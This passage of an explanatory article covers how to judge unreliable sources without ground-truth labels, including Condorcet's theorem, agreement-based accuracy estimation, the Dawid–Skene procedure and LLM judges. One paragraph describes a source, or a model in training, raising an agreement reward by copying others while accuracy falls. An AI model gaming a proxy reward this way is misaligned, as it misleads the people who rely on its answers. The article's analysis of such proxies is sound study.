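# Learning from unreliable sources without ground-truth labels: what quality proxies can and cannot show

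## What does it mean to trust a source when no answer can be checked?

Learning from unreliable sources without ground-truth labels means deciding what to believe when several people or instruments report on the same questions and nobody has the correct answers to check the reports against. Computer scientists often call this problem truth discovery, and medical researchers speak of evaluating a test without a gold standard. The mathematics goes back at least to 1785, when the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out how likely a majority vote is to be right. Today the problem arises on crowdsourcing platforms, where firms pay strangers to label images, and when companies use large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that produce text, to grade the output of other AI systems.

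A source is anything that gives reports, such as a person, a medical test, a website or a language model. An item is one question or case on which the sources report. Each item has a correct answer, called the ground truth, but the person who must act on the reports has only a table of who reported what. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, give the examples of an investment company weighing its analysts' recommendations and a panel of physicians discussing a difficult tumour. They ask which sources in such a table are the most reliable and what the best answer to each item is. It helps to keep these questions separate because, as Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019) point out in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, a crowdsourcing platform may be unable to replace an old method of combining answers and still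 want to know which of its workers are reliable.

Without correct answers to check a source against, the user relies on a quality proxy, an observable quantity used in place of accuracy. The most common proxy is agreement with other sources.

All this assumes that a correct answer exists. A jury's question has one, since the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but a question of taste may not. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, study language models' advice on business decisions for which correctness may be undefined. Instead of estimating correctness, they measure how far the circumstances can change before the model reverses its recommendation. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, suggest defining the correct choice as whatever an infinitely large population would choose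 by majority. The mathematics still applies under this definition, but an accurate source is then one that predicts popular opinion.

### Why the truth is missing

Sometimes an answer could be checked, but the check is expensive or invasive. A patient may take a cheap test and never have the gold standard (a reference test that makes no errors) because of its price, its risks or the patient's own refusal. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles on how to evaluate medical tests when some or all patients don't have the gold standard. Using only the patients who did have it can be misleading. Doctors tend to send people for the gold standard test when they already look ill, so a new test may perform quite differently on them than on all patients.

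In other cases, the truth comes out only after the decision. Someone who buys shares on an analyst's advice will learn in a year whether the advice was good, but by then the money is spent. Worse, the decision can prevent anyone from learning the answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) mentions predictions of reoffending. If a judge jails a suspect, nobody finds out what the suspect would have done if released.

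Sometimes nobody available can judge whether an answer is right. Economists use the term credence goods for services like car repair, where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer does not. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016) note in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* that a car's owner may not even be able to tell whether the mechanic replaced a broken part or repaired it. The owner can learn little about the work from the fact that the car runs. The mechanic at least knows what was done, but when a chess engine plays far better than any human, Fluri and colleagues note, people can see who won the game but cannot determine whether a particular move was right.

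Medicine has a milder version of the same problem. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reports that most conditions have no single error-free test, and that researchers often let a panel of experts decide who was ill. They then measure a new test against the panel's judgments, which also come from fallible sources.

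The remedy depends on why the user can't check the answers. If checking every answer would take too much work, the user can check a few. If the truth emerges only after the decision, sources still build up a track record that helps with the next one. If nobody can judge the answers, neither remedy is available, and the user has to rely entirely on proxies.

### Measuring how good a source is

Accuracy is the share of items on which a source is right, and it can be high even when the source is worthless. If one person in a hundred has a disease, a test that comes back negative for everybody is 99% accurate. Sensitivity and specificity make the problem visible. Sensitivity is the share of true "yes" cases that a source reports as "yes", and specificity is the share of true "no" cases that it reports as "no". The worthless test has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. The average of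 the two, called balanced accuracy, is 50%, the same as flipping a coin would achieve on average.

The running example has three advisers who answer yes/no questions. Yes and no are each the true answer half the time. One adviser is right 90% of the time, another 80% and the third 60%. These rates are the same whether the true answer is yes or no, so each adviser's sensitivity and specificity equal their accuracy. The advisers' errors are independent.

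Independent errors do not mean unrelated reports. The advisers agree with one another often, simply because all of them are often right. Independence means that, once the true answer to an item is fixed, one adviser's mistake tells us nothing about whether another has made one too. The 90% adviser errs on one item in ten and the 80% adviser on one in five, so both should err together on 2% of items. If they erred together on 8%, their errors would be positively correlated. (Correlation is a measure of how far two quantities go together, running from −1 to 1, with 0 where there is no such tendency.)

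How good is a majority vote of the three? It is right whenever at least two of them are.

| Who is right | Calculation | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| All three advisers | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 43.2% |
| Only the 90% and 80% advisers | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 28.8% |
| Only the 90% and 60% advisers | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 10.8% |
| Only the 80% and 60% advisers | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 4.8% |
| Majority right | | 87.6% |

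So the vote is 2.4 points less accurate than the 90% adviser alone, because the two weaker advisers outvote the best one on 12% of items. They correct a wrong answer on 4.8% of all items and overrule a right one on 7.2%.

### Condorcet's theorem

This may look like a counterexample to the best-known result in the field, the Condorcet jury theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, the theorem concerns a choice between two alternatives, one of them correct, and rests on two conditions. Voters must beat chance, each being right with a probability *p* above one half, and they must err independently. The probability that a majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For *N* voters, of whom *m* = (*N* + 1)/2 make a majority, that probability is

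$$P_N = \sum_{h=m}^{N} \binom{N}{h} p^h (1-p)^{N-h}.$$

The theorem works like repeated tosses of a coin slightly biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the less likely it is that most of them land on the wrong side. If three independent advisers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, and with thirteen advisers the figure passes 99%. If *p* is below one half, the effect reverses, and the majority's chance of being wrong approaches 100% as the group grows.

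The three advisers satisfy both conditions, but they don't have the equal competence that the classic version builds into the first one by using a single *p* for everybody. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, report that even without equal competence, the majority approaches certainty as independent voters multiply, so long as their average competence stays above one half. However, accuracy no longer has to rise as voters are added. For example, adding an 80% adviser and a 60% adviser to a 90% adviser makes the majority less accurate than the 90% adviser alone.

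Independence is the easier of the two conditions to violate. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee it, because jurors who never speak to one another may all have heard the same lying witness. The theorem also assumes that jurors are honest. Wang, Muller and Sun, in *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information*, observe that jurors in these models make mistakes but don't scheme, whereas someone posting fake reviews of malware in an app store has no fixed probability of being right. An attacker chooses the report that does the most harm under whatever rule the reader uses.

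If the user knows how accurate each adviser is, equal votes are usually the wrong rule. Shapley and Grofman give the best rule for independent advisers and equally likely answers, which is to weight each vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of that adviser's odds of being right. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so the user can multiply the odds of the advisers on each side and compare the results. The 90% adviser's odds are 9 to 1. The other two have odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, which multiply to only 6 to 1, so the user should follow the 90% adviser even when both of the others disagree.

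Weaker advisers can still be useful. Shapley and Grofman also consider a group of five with competences of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. Following one of the best members is right 90.0% of the time and a simple majority 87.7%, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. It follows the two best members when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

### What people use in place of accuracy

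The catch is that the rule needs the accuracies, which nobody has. The usual substitutes are these:

- Agreement: how often a source gives the same answer as the other sources, or as their majority.
- Closeness: how far a source's reports lie from everyone else's on average, for reports such as estimates or rankings that rarely match exactly.
- Self-consistency: whether a source gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question.
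- Logical consistency: whether a source's answers to related questions can all be true together.
- Confidence: how sure a source claims to be.
- Credentials: degrees, titles and posts, which figure in the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of how novices judge experts.
- Track record: accuracy on earlier items whose answers have since come out.
- Peer ratings: what other sources think of this one's competence.

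A logical consistency check can prove that a source has made a mistake, but it cannot prove that the source's answers are true, because false answers can be consistent with each other. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a forecaster who gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the two is wrong.

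Most of the other proxies give only statistical evidence, which can be weak. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers to each question in every run. The most common answer was more likely to be right when a larger share of answers matched it, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The exact figures may not hold for newer models.

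### One proxy, three uses

A proxy can serve as a weight when someone combines reports, a reward when they train or pay a source, or a score when they evaluate it. Evidence that a proxy works for one use doesn't show that it works for the others, though people often argue as if it did. Agreement with the majority, which Grofman and colleagues describe as a way to mark a true-false exam without an answer key, illustrates the problem. It ranks the advisers in the running example correctly, with the 90% adviser siding with the majority on 88% of items, the 80% adviser on 86% and the 60% adviser on 70%.

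Now use those percentages as weights, by putting them into Shapley and Grofman's formula as if they were accuracies. The best adviser's odds come out at about 7 to 1, while the odds of the other two multiply to about 14 to 1. The two weaker advisers can again outvote the best one, and the elaborate weighted vote turns out to be a plain majority vote, still right 87.6% of the time. A ranking was not enough here; the sizes of the gaps mattered too. (When errors are independent, the user can do better by working back from the agreement between pairs of advisers, as Parisi and colleagues showed.)

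Agreement with the majority is a worse guide when it is used as a reward, because the source can change its answers to increase it. Suppose the user pays the 80% adviser for each answer that matches the majority. That adviser can copy the 60% adviser. Two identical votes out of three are always a majority, so the copier's agreement rises from 86% to 100%, while its accuracy and the majority's both fall to 60%. Copying the 90% adviser would have earned the same pay and raised the majority's accuracy to 90%, so the reward doesn't favour the better choice. Training a model on a proxy carries the same risk, since training changes the model in whatever direction raises the reward.

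Someone deciding whether to rely on a source at all needs to know how often it is wrong. A score can rank sources correctly and still be little help with this, since agreement overstates the 60% adviser's accuracy by ten points. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured the corresponding gap for self-consistency in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They gave two AI models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance questions with known answers, mostly from professional exams, each in its original form and in several altered versions. Keeping only the highly consistent answers, about 90% of the total, cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. This helps someone who wants to discard bad answers, but 60% of all the wrong answers still passed the filter, and for most of these the model had given the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Zhang and colleagues recommend estimating the remaining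 error on a small sample with known answers before relying on such a filter in a new field.

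## Why can reliability not be read from the reports alone?

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) starts from the result that nobody can estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled data without an assumption. Such data carry no information about how the correct answers depend on the items, so they are consistent with any accuracy.

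The reports from the three advisers in the running example are consistent with very different sets of accuracies. The 60% adviser gives the same answer as the 90% adviser on 58% of items, and the same answer as the 80% adviser on 56%. If an answer key copied the 60% adviser's answers, that adviser would always be right, the 90% adviser would be right 58% of the time, and the 80% adviser 56%. If every answer in that key were reversed, the 60% adviser would always be wrong. Nothing in the reports contradicts either key. Asking more questions doesn't help, because both keys can be constructed for any number of questions. In statistical terms, the accuracies are not identifiable, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would fit more than one set of values.

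Knowing the correct answers in one setting is also not enough to measure reliability in another. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that moves from a setting where the correct answers are known to one where they aren't. They prove that its accuracy in the new setting can be determined only if the relationship between items and correct answers there can be determined too. Estimating a classifier's accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

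Suppose half the patients in one hospital are ill, and a medical test catches 90% of the ill and clears 60% of the healthy. The test is right 75% of the time and comes back positive for 65% of patients. In a second hospital, it comes back positive for 75%. If the test still catches and clears the same shares of people, 70% of the new patients are ill and its accuracy has risen to 81%. If instead each result still implies the same chance of illness as before, only 55% are ill and accuracy has fallen to 73%. Garg and colleagues show that no single estimation method can be correct in both situations. Testing more patients in the second hospital would measure the positive rate more precisely but wouldn't reveal which explanation is true. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point about unlabelled data generally.

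The problem also affects firms that use LLMs to label text. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show that when a panel of models labels a set of items and the models' errors may be related in any way, the share of items that are truly positive (toxic posts, say) could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the panel flags 30% of posts, the flags might be unrelated to toxicity, in which case the 30% gives no information about how many posts are toxic. Assuming that toxic posts attract at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't help, because the two could still attract equal numbers. Chen and colleagues also prove that any method that always reports an interval, and is guaranteed to cover the truth 95% of the time, must report the useless interval from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

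A little outside evidence narrows the range of possible toxic shares. If checked examples show that the panel flags at least 80% of toxic posts, the toxic share is at most 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%. If they also show that it passes at least 90% of harmless posts, the share is at least about 22%.

Logic alone does rule out some possibilities. When two advisers disagree on a yes/no question, one of them is wrong. The 90% and 80% advisers disagree on 26% of items, so their error rates must add up to at least 26%, and a user who requires 90% accuracy from both can tell that at least one falls short. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, uses this principle to build alarms for LLM judges (models that grade the output of other models). But two judges that always agree never set off such an alarm, since both could be right every time or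 wrong every time. A single source provides even less information. If it answers "yes" to four questions and "no" to six, Corrada-Emmanuel counts 35 possible combinations of how many "yes" answers and how many "no" answers are correct, ranging from all wrong to all right.

To get further, the user has to assume something about the errors, usually that they are independent. This assumption is enough to reject the answer key copied from the 60% adviser. If that key were correct and errors were independent, the other two advisers would agree on only 51% of items, but they agree on 74%. Some wrong explanations are still consistent with the reports under this assumption.

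### The flip

When "yes" and "no" are equally common, two independent advisers with accuracies *p* and *q* give the same answer with probability

$$a = pq + (1-p)(1-q),$$

because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. Replace *p* by 1 − *p* and *q* by 1 − *q*, and the two terms change places while the sum stays the same. So three advisers who are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time produce exactly the same agreement rates as three who are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. Looking at all three together doesn't separate the two cases, since in both of them everyone says "yes" on 22% of items.

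In an example from Steinhardt and Liang, a model learns to tell images of handwritten 0s from images of handwritten 1s, and then "0" and "1" swap meanings. The images and the model's outputs stay the same, but every answer that used to be right is now wrong. With all ten digits, there are more than 3.6 million ways to reassign the names. Steinhardt and Liang's method therefore reports the lowest error rate over all reassignments, which they call the optimistic risk. It equals the true error rate only if the model's categories already match the real ones.

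The standard way to choose between the two explanations is to assume that most sources beat chance. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) requires more than half of the classifiers to have a balanced accuracy above 50%, and notes that this kind of problem always needs such an assumption "or a variant thereof". A flip turns every source that beats chance into one that does worse than chance, so only one of the two explanations can satisfy the requirement. This is a mild assumption about trained physicians, but it is riskier for questions on which a misconception is widespread, because most people may do worse than chance on them.

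Knowing how common each answer is can also work. Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, point out that people often do know this, for example from records of how frequent a disease is. Say that 75% of the true answers are "yes". An adviser who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of item will then say "yes" on 70% of items, while one who is right 10% of the time will say it on only 30%. If *π* is the known share of true "yes" answers and *r* is the share of items on which the adviser says "no", the adviser's accuracy is

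$$p = \frac{\pi - r}{2\pi - 1}.$$

This works even with a single adviser. However, it fails when *π* is one half, because every adviser of this kind then says "yes" half the time, whatever their accuracy. It also requires the adviser to be equally accurate on both kinds of item. In this example, an adviser who said "no" on 80% of items would get an accuracy of −10%, which is impossible, so in that case the assumption is clearly false.

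### Two sources are too few

Let's now grant that the advisers beat chance, so that the flip is out of the way, and suppose that only the 90% and 80% advisers are available. They agree on 74% of items. So would two advisers who are right 98% and 75% of the time. Rearranging the formula for agreement shows why:

$$(2p-1)(2q-1) = 2a-1.$$

The right-hand side is 0.48, which equals both 0.8 × 0.6 and 0.96 × 0.5, so this one equation can't determine the two accuracies. The rest of the table adds no information, because both answers are equally common. The user can't even tell which adviser is better, because swapping the two accuracies leaves the product unchanged. The user can conclude only that each adviser is right at least 74% of the time, because neither factor on the left can be larger than 1, so each must be at least 0.48.

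A third independent adviser resolves the ambiguity. Suppose this adviser is right 60% of the time, and agrees with the first adviser on 58% of items and with the second on 56%. If the first were right 98% of the time, that rate of agreement would mean the third is right about 58% of the time. If the second were right 75% of the time, the third would have to be right 62% of the time. The third adviser can't have both accuracies, so the user can reject the combination of 98% and 75%.

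Medical researchers usually have more unknowns than this, because a test's sensitivity and specificity can differ and nobody knows how common the disease is. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent counts in the data. Three tests can produce eight patterns of positive and negative results, but only seven of the eight counts are free to vary because the total number of patients is fixed. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

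| Design | Unknowns | Independent counts |
|---|---|---|
| One test, one population | 3 | 1 |
| Two tests, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |

So a second population can substitute for a third test, provided that the disease is more common in one population than in the other and that the tests work equally well in both. In general, *R* tests on *S* populations involve 2*R* + *S* unknowns and *S*(2^*R* − 1) counts. There are enough counts when

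$$S \geq \frac{R}{2^{R-1}-1},$$

a condition that *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* credits to the statisticians Hui and Walter.

Even with enough counts, the estimates can be wrong. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the two-population design can perform very badly when the disease is about equally common in both populations. Three tests give seven counts for seven unknowns, but the flip's mirror-image solution still fits perfectly. Lewis and Torgerson also note that each correlation between tests that the researcher allows for adds another unknown, so three tests on one population leave no room for any. Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior beliefs, can produce an estimate even from one test, but then the prior beliefs have to make up for the missing counts.

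The third source also has to be independent, which can be hard to judge. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study of typhoid tests in Nairobi, needed three tests because it had only one population. The paper treats the tests as independent because they have different targets. But one test detects *Salmonella* antigens, while the other two detect antibodies. If antibodies from an earlier infection can linger in a healthy patient's blood, they could cause false positives on both antibody tests.

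### Copying the honest group

Sources may also try to deceive. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies raters who may collude and who know exactly how the honest raters behave. If fewer than half of the raters are honest, the others can rate as honest raters would if the items' true qualities were shuffled, so the ratings alone don't show which group is honest.

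A hypothetical review site covers six restaurants, of which A, B and C are good and D, E and F are bad. Four of the ten reviewers are honest. They praise A, B and C and criticize the rest, with occasional slips. Four others work for D. They praise A, B and D and criticize the rest, with slips at the same rate. The last two rate at random.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
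| Four honest reviewers | good | good | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Four paid reviewers | good | good | bad | good | bad | bad |

The site's owner sees two groups of the same size, with the same amount of agreement inside each. Swapping C and D would swap the groups and change nothing else about the data. The owner therefore can't work out from the ratings alone which group is honest. More reviews wouldn't help if both groups kept writing them. Assuming that most sources beat chance doesn't help either, because the paid reviewers are right about four of the six restaurants.

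The owner can find out which group to trust by eating at C, but not by eating at A, which both groups praise. In practice, one check may not be enough, because the owner may misjudge a meal and doesn't know in advance which items matter. Steinhardt and colleagues use this idea in their algorithm, which has the owner rate a small number of items. If a fifth of the raters are honest, the owner has at most five candidate groups to consider, because no more than five separate groups can be as large as the honest one.

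An owner who can't check anything has to accept several possible answers. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) formalizes this as list-decodable learning, in which the algorithm may return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. It also defines semi-verified learning, in which the algorithm uses a small amount of trusted information to pick out the right one.

### One trusted rater

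Sometimes the owner can't check any items but knows somebody reliable. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011) prove that one such person can be enough, even if that person isn't very accurate. They study spam and abuse on online forums. The technology site Slashdot, for example, had 25 trusted moderators who couldn't keep up with thousands of posts, so it needed ratings from ordinary users whose reliability it didn't know.

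In the model, every post is either good or bad. Each rater has some probability of rating a post correctly, which is the same for every post but can differ between raters. Raters err independently. These probabilities are unknown to the forum, except that one particular rater is known to be right more than half the time.

Ghosh and colleagues first sort the posts into two piles using an eigenvector, a standard tool for finding the main pattern in a table of numbers. A rater who is right 80% of the time gives two posts of the same kind the same rating 68% of the time, getting either both right (64%) or both wrong (4%). A rater who is right only 20% of the time does so equally often. Either rater gives two posts of different kinds the same rating only 32% of the time. Even raters who are usually wrong therefore help to sort the posts, and only those who guess at random are no use.

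The sorting doesn't show which pile is the spam, so the forum uses the trusted rater to decide. Of the two possible labellings, it picks the one that matches the trusted rater's ratings on at least half of the posts. The forum doesn't need to know how far above 50% this rater's accuracy is, but a rater who barely beats chance must rate many more posts before the comparison is dependable. If the rater is right 60% of the time and the forum accepts a 5% risk of failure, the theorem requires almost 900 posts. It also requires a large number of raters. These are worst-case figures, and in simulations the method was accurate with far fewer posts and raters.

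With enough raters and posts, the share of posts that the method gets wrong is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{\bar{\kappa}\, n}} + \frac{1}{\bar{\kappa}\, T},$$

where *n* is the number of raters, *T* is the number of posts and κ̄ is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all raters, a measure of how informative they are. The errors therefore die out as raters and posts multiply, unless almost everyone is guessing.

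These results depend heavily on the model. The guarantee can still hold when a small share of raters collude, but the review site is far from meeting its conditions, because the paid reviewers are wrong about C and D on purpose rather than at random. They are also right about most restaurants, so if the owner knows only that a reviewer is right more than half the time, that reviewer could still be one of the four who work for D.

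## When does agreement show which sources are accurate?

Agreement shows which sources are accurate when sources err independently and most of them do better than chance. With enough items, a user can then work out how accurate each source is and combine the reports about as well as someone who knew the accuracies from the start.

### Working back from agreement to accuracy

The equation for two advisers in the previous section holds only if "yes" and "no" are equally common and each adviser is equally accurate on both. Parisi and colleagues drop both restrictions by using covariance instead of the agreement rate. If each "yes" counts as +1 and each "no" as −1, the covariance of two sources is the average product of their deviations from their own average reports. It is positive when the two tend to say "yes" to the same items.

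If two sources make errors independently, their reports have zero covariance among the items whose true answer is "yes", and also among the items whose true answer is "no". Any covariance across all the items must therefore come from the truth, which affects both sources' reports.

A source with sensitivity *ψ* and specificity *η* has an average report of 2*ψ* − 1 on the true "yes" items and 1 − 2*η* on the true "no" items. The gap between these averages is 2(*ψ* + *η* − 1), or 2(2*A* − 1) if *A* is the source's balanced accuracy. The covariance is the product of the two sources' gaps, multiplied by the share of true "yes" items and the share of true "no" items. If *b* is the share of true "yes" items minus the share of true "no" items, this comes to

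$$C_{ij} = (1-b^2)(2A_i-1)(2A_j-1).$$

In the running example, *b* is zero. The 90% and 80% advisers have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, the 90% and 60% advisers have 0.16, and the 80% and 60% advisers have 0.12. A user who sees only these three numbers can recover the accuracies. To isolate the 90% adviser, multiply the two covariances that involve this adviser and divide by the one that doesn't, so that everybody else cancels out:

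$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12}} = \sqrt{0.64} = 0.8.$$

Since 2*A* − 1 = 0.8, the adviser is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.6 and 0.2 for the other two, so they are right 80% and 60% of the time. The square root could also be −0.8, which is the flipped solution again, but the user rules it out by assuming that most sources do better than chance.

If the two answers aren't equally common, the user gets the right ranking but the wrong numbers. Suppose only 10% of the true answers are "yes". Then 1 − *b*² is 0.36, and the calculation gives 0.48 for the 90% adviser instead of 0.8. The other advisers' figures shrink in the same proportion, so the order survives. Jaffe and colleagues recover the actual figures by looking at three sources at a time. The average product of three sources' deviations is

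$$T_{ijk} = -2b(1-b^2)(2A_i-1)(2A_j-1)(2A_k-1),$$

which is zero when both answers are equally common. Comparing it with the covariances of pairs reveals *b*, and from *b* and each source's share of "yes" reports the user can work out sensitivity and specificity separately. For this step, errors have to be independent in every group of three sources as well as in every pair.

These results assume an unlimited number of questions. With 100 questions, Parisi and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.10 for the smallest covariance, 0.12. If that covariance were estimated at 0.02 and the other two were exact, the 90% adviser's estimated accuracy would be 148%. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.01, and a chance error of that size moves the estimate by about two percentage points. A weak source makes the estimates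 for the other sources more sensitive to chance error, because the calculation divides by a covariance close to zero.

A larger panel helps because it contains many groups of three to average over. Parisi and colleagues do this by finding the leading eigenvector of the covariance table. Each classifier's entry in the eigenvector is proportional to 2*A* − 1, where *A* is its balanced accuracy. In their simulations, 100 classifiers with balanced accuracies between 30% and 80% answered 600 questions. Ranking the classifiers by their entries put the best one first in at least 80% of runs and among the top five in more than 99%.

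A larger panel also lets the user test whether errors are independent. Three sources are rarely enough, because some set of three accuracies can nearly always explain their three covariances. Four sources have six covariances but only four accuracies, so if errors are independent, *C*₁₂*C*₃₄, *C*₁₃*C*₂₄ and *C*₁₄*C*₂₃ must all be equal. If these products differ by more than chance allows, the errors aren't independent.

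### From accuracies to weights

Once the user has the accuracies, a short calculation gives the log-odds weights from the first section. Suppose the 90% adviser says "yes" and the other two say "no". The probability of this happening is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 7.2%, if the truth is "yes", and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 4.8%, if the truth is "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, "yes" is now 1.5 times as likely as "no".

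Dividing one product by the other leaves a factor of *p*/(1 − *p*) for each adviser, and the logarithm of that factor is the adviser's weight. The 90% adviser's weight of 2.20 is more than the other advisers' weights combined (1.39 + 0.41), so the weighted vote always follows that adviser.

Asking the other two advisers still helps you judge how far to trust the answer. When all three agree, they are right 98% of the time. When the other two disagree with the adviser who is right 90% of the time overall, that adviser has only a 60% chance of being right.

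If a source's sensitivity *ψ* and specificity *η* differ, its "yes" and "no" answers should get different weights. A "yes" gets weight log(*ψ*/(1 − *η*)) and a "no" gets log(*η*/(1 − *ψ*)). For example, if a medical test detects 60% of ill people and clears 99% of healthy people, a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 60, while a negative result divides them by only about 2.5.

Parisi and colleagues use a simpler rule, which they call the spectral meta-learner. It weights each source by its entry in the eigenvector, and so by 2*A* − 1. This approximates the log-odds well when every source's accuracy is close to 50%, but it gives very accurate sources too little weight. In the running example the weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so the 90% adviser ties with the other two when they both disagree with it. Breaking these ties with a coin toss gives 88.8% accuracy, which is better than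 the majority's 87.6% but worse than the 90% that log-odds weights achieve. Jaffe and colleagues avoid the problem by putting their estimates of sensitivity and specificity into the log-odds formula. Their version does better when a few sources are much more accurate than the rest.

### The Dawid–Skene procedure

The best-known method is older than these. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were concerned with errors in patients' medical records, where nobody knows the patient's true response. If the user knew the true answers, estimating each source's error rates would be easy, and if the user knew the error rates, log-odds weights would give the most likely answers. The procedure starts with a guess and alternates between the two problems:

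1. Guess the answer to each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each source gives each answer when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no".
3. Use these error rates to work out how probable each answer is for each item.
4. Count again, with an item that is 80% likely to be a "yes" counting as 0.8 of a "yes" and 0.2 of a "no". Return to step 3, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

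The same steps work for more than two categories. For each source, the user then keeps a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often the source reports each category when a given category is true. A doctor who always grades patients one step too healthy can be very useful, because the procedure can estimate that error and correct the grades.

Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyse a simplified version with a single accuracy per source. Here is what that version does with the three advisers, given unlimited questions:

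| Stage | 90% adviser | 80% adviser | 60% adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 88.0% | 86.0% | 70.0% |
| After one more round | 86.5% | 83.7% | 63.3% |
| After twelve more rounds | 87.4% | 82.0% | 60.2% |
| Where it ends up | 90.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% |

The method quickly identifies the 60% adviser as weak, but takes much longer to separate the other two. The weights take twelve rounds to favour the 90% adviser over the other two combined. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure".

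Each round of the procedure revises the estimates so that the observed reports become more probable, or at least no less probable. But it may stop at a local maximum, where small changes to the estimates no longer help even though a very different set would make the reports more probable. The result therefore depends on the starting estimates.

For example, suppose the user starts by treating the 60% adviser's answers as the truth. Step 2 then estimates this adviser's accuracy at 100%, which gives the adviser infinite weight. Step 3 therefore returns the same answers, and the procedure stops at once with the worst adviser rated perfect. This is the same problem as the copied answer key in the previous section. Gao and Zhou prevent it by keeping every estimate slightly away from 0 and 1.

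If the user rounded the probabilities in step 3 to definite answers in the running example, the procedure would keep returning the majority's answers, because weights based on agreement with the majority reproduce those answers, as in the first section.

Estimates of a rater's accuracy are often exactly 0 or 1, even without rounding. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, find such estimates implausible because hardly any rater is perfect. Their software instead uses a weak prior that raters are fairly good. By default, this prior has about as much weight as eight earlier ratings, 60% of them correct.

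Another remedy is a better starting point. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, split the sources into three groups and estimate each group's average error rates from how the groups' reports correlate, much as the covariance method does for three advisers. They prove that a single round of the Dawid–Skene procedure from this starting point comes close to the lowest error rate that any method could guarantee. One of their conditions is that the average source in every group is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, though individual sources can be arbitrarily inaccurate.

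Using agreement to find accurate sources is worth the extra effort over a simple majority vote when most sources are useless. Suppose ten of 101 raters are always right and the other 91 guess at random. The majority is right only about 85% of the time. But the ten good raters always agree with one another, while a guesser agrees with any other rater only half the time, so a method that looks at agreement can pick out the ten and be right every time. Gao and Zhou construct a case in which most workers are spammers and the majority vote never becomes reliable, however many workers join, while the Dawid–Skene error rate falls exponentially. They also warn that the majority vote is more robust when the Dawid–Skene model is wrong, as it is when sources share errors.

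### Average distance

Both methods so far need reports that fall into categories. Meir and colleagues propose a simpler method based on the closeness proxy from the first section, in which the user trusts the sources whose average distance to all the others is small. It applies whenever the user can measure the distance between two reports, even if the reports are translations.

They call the reasoning behind this the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. Good sources resemble one another because they are all close to the truth, while each bad source is bad in its own way. For squared distances, their theorem says that a source's expected average distance *D* from the others is

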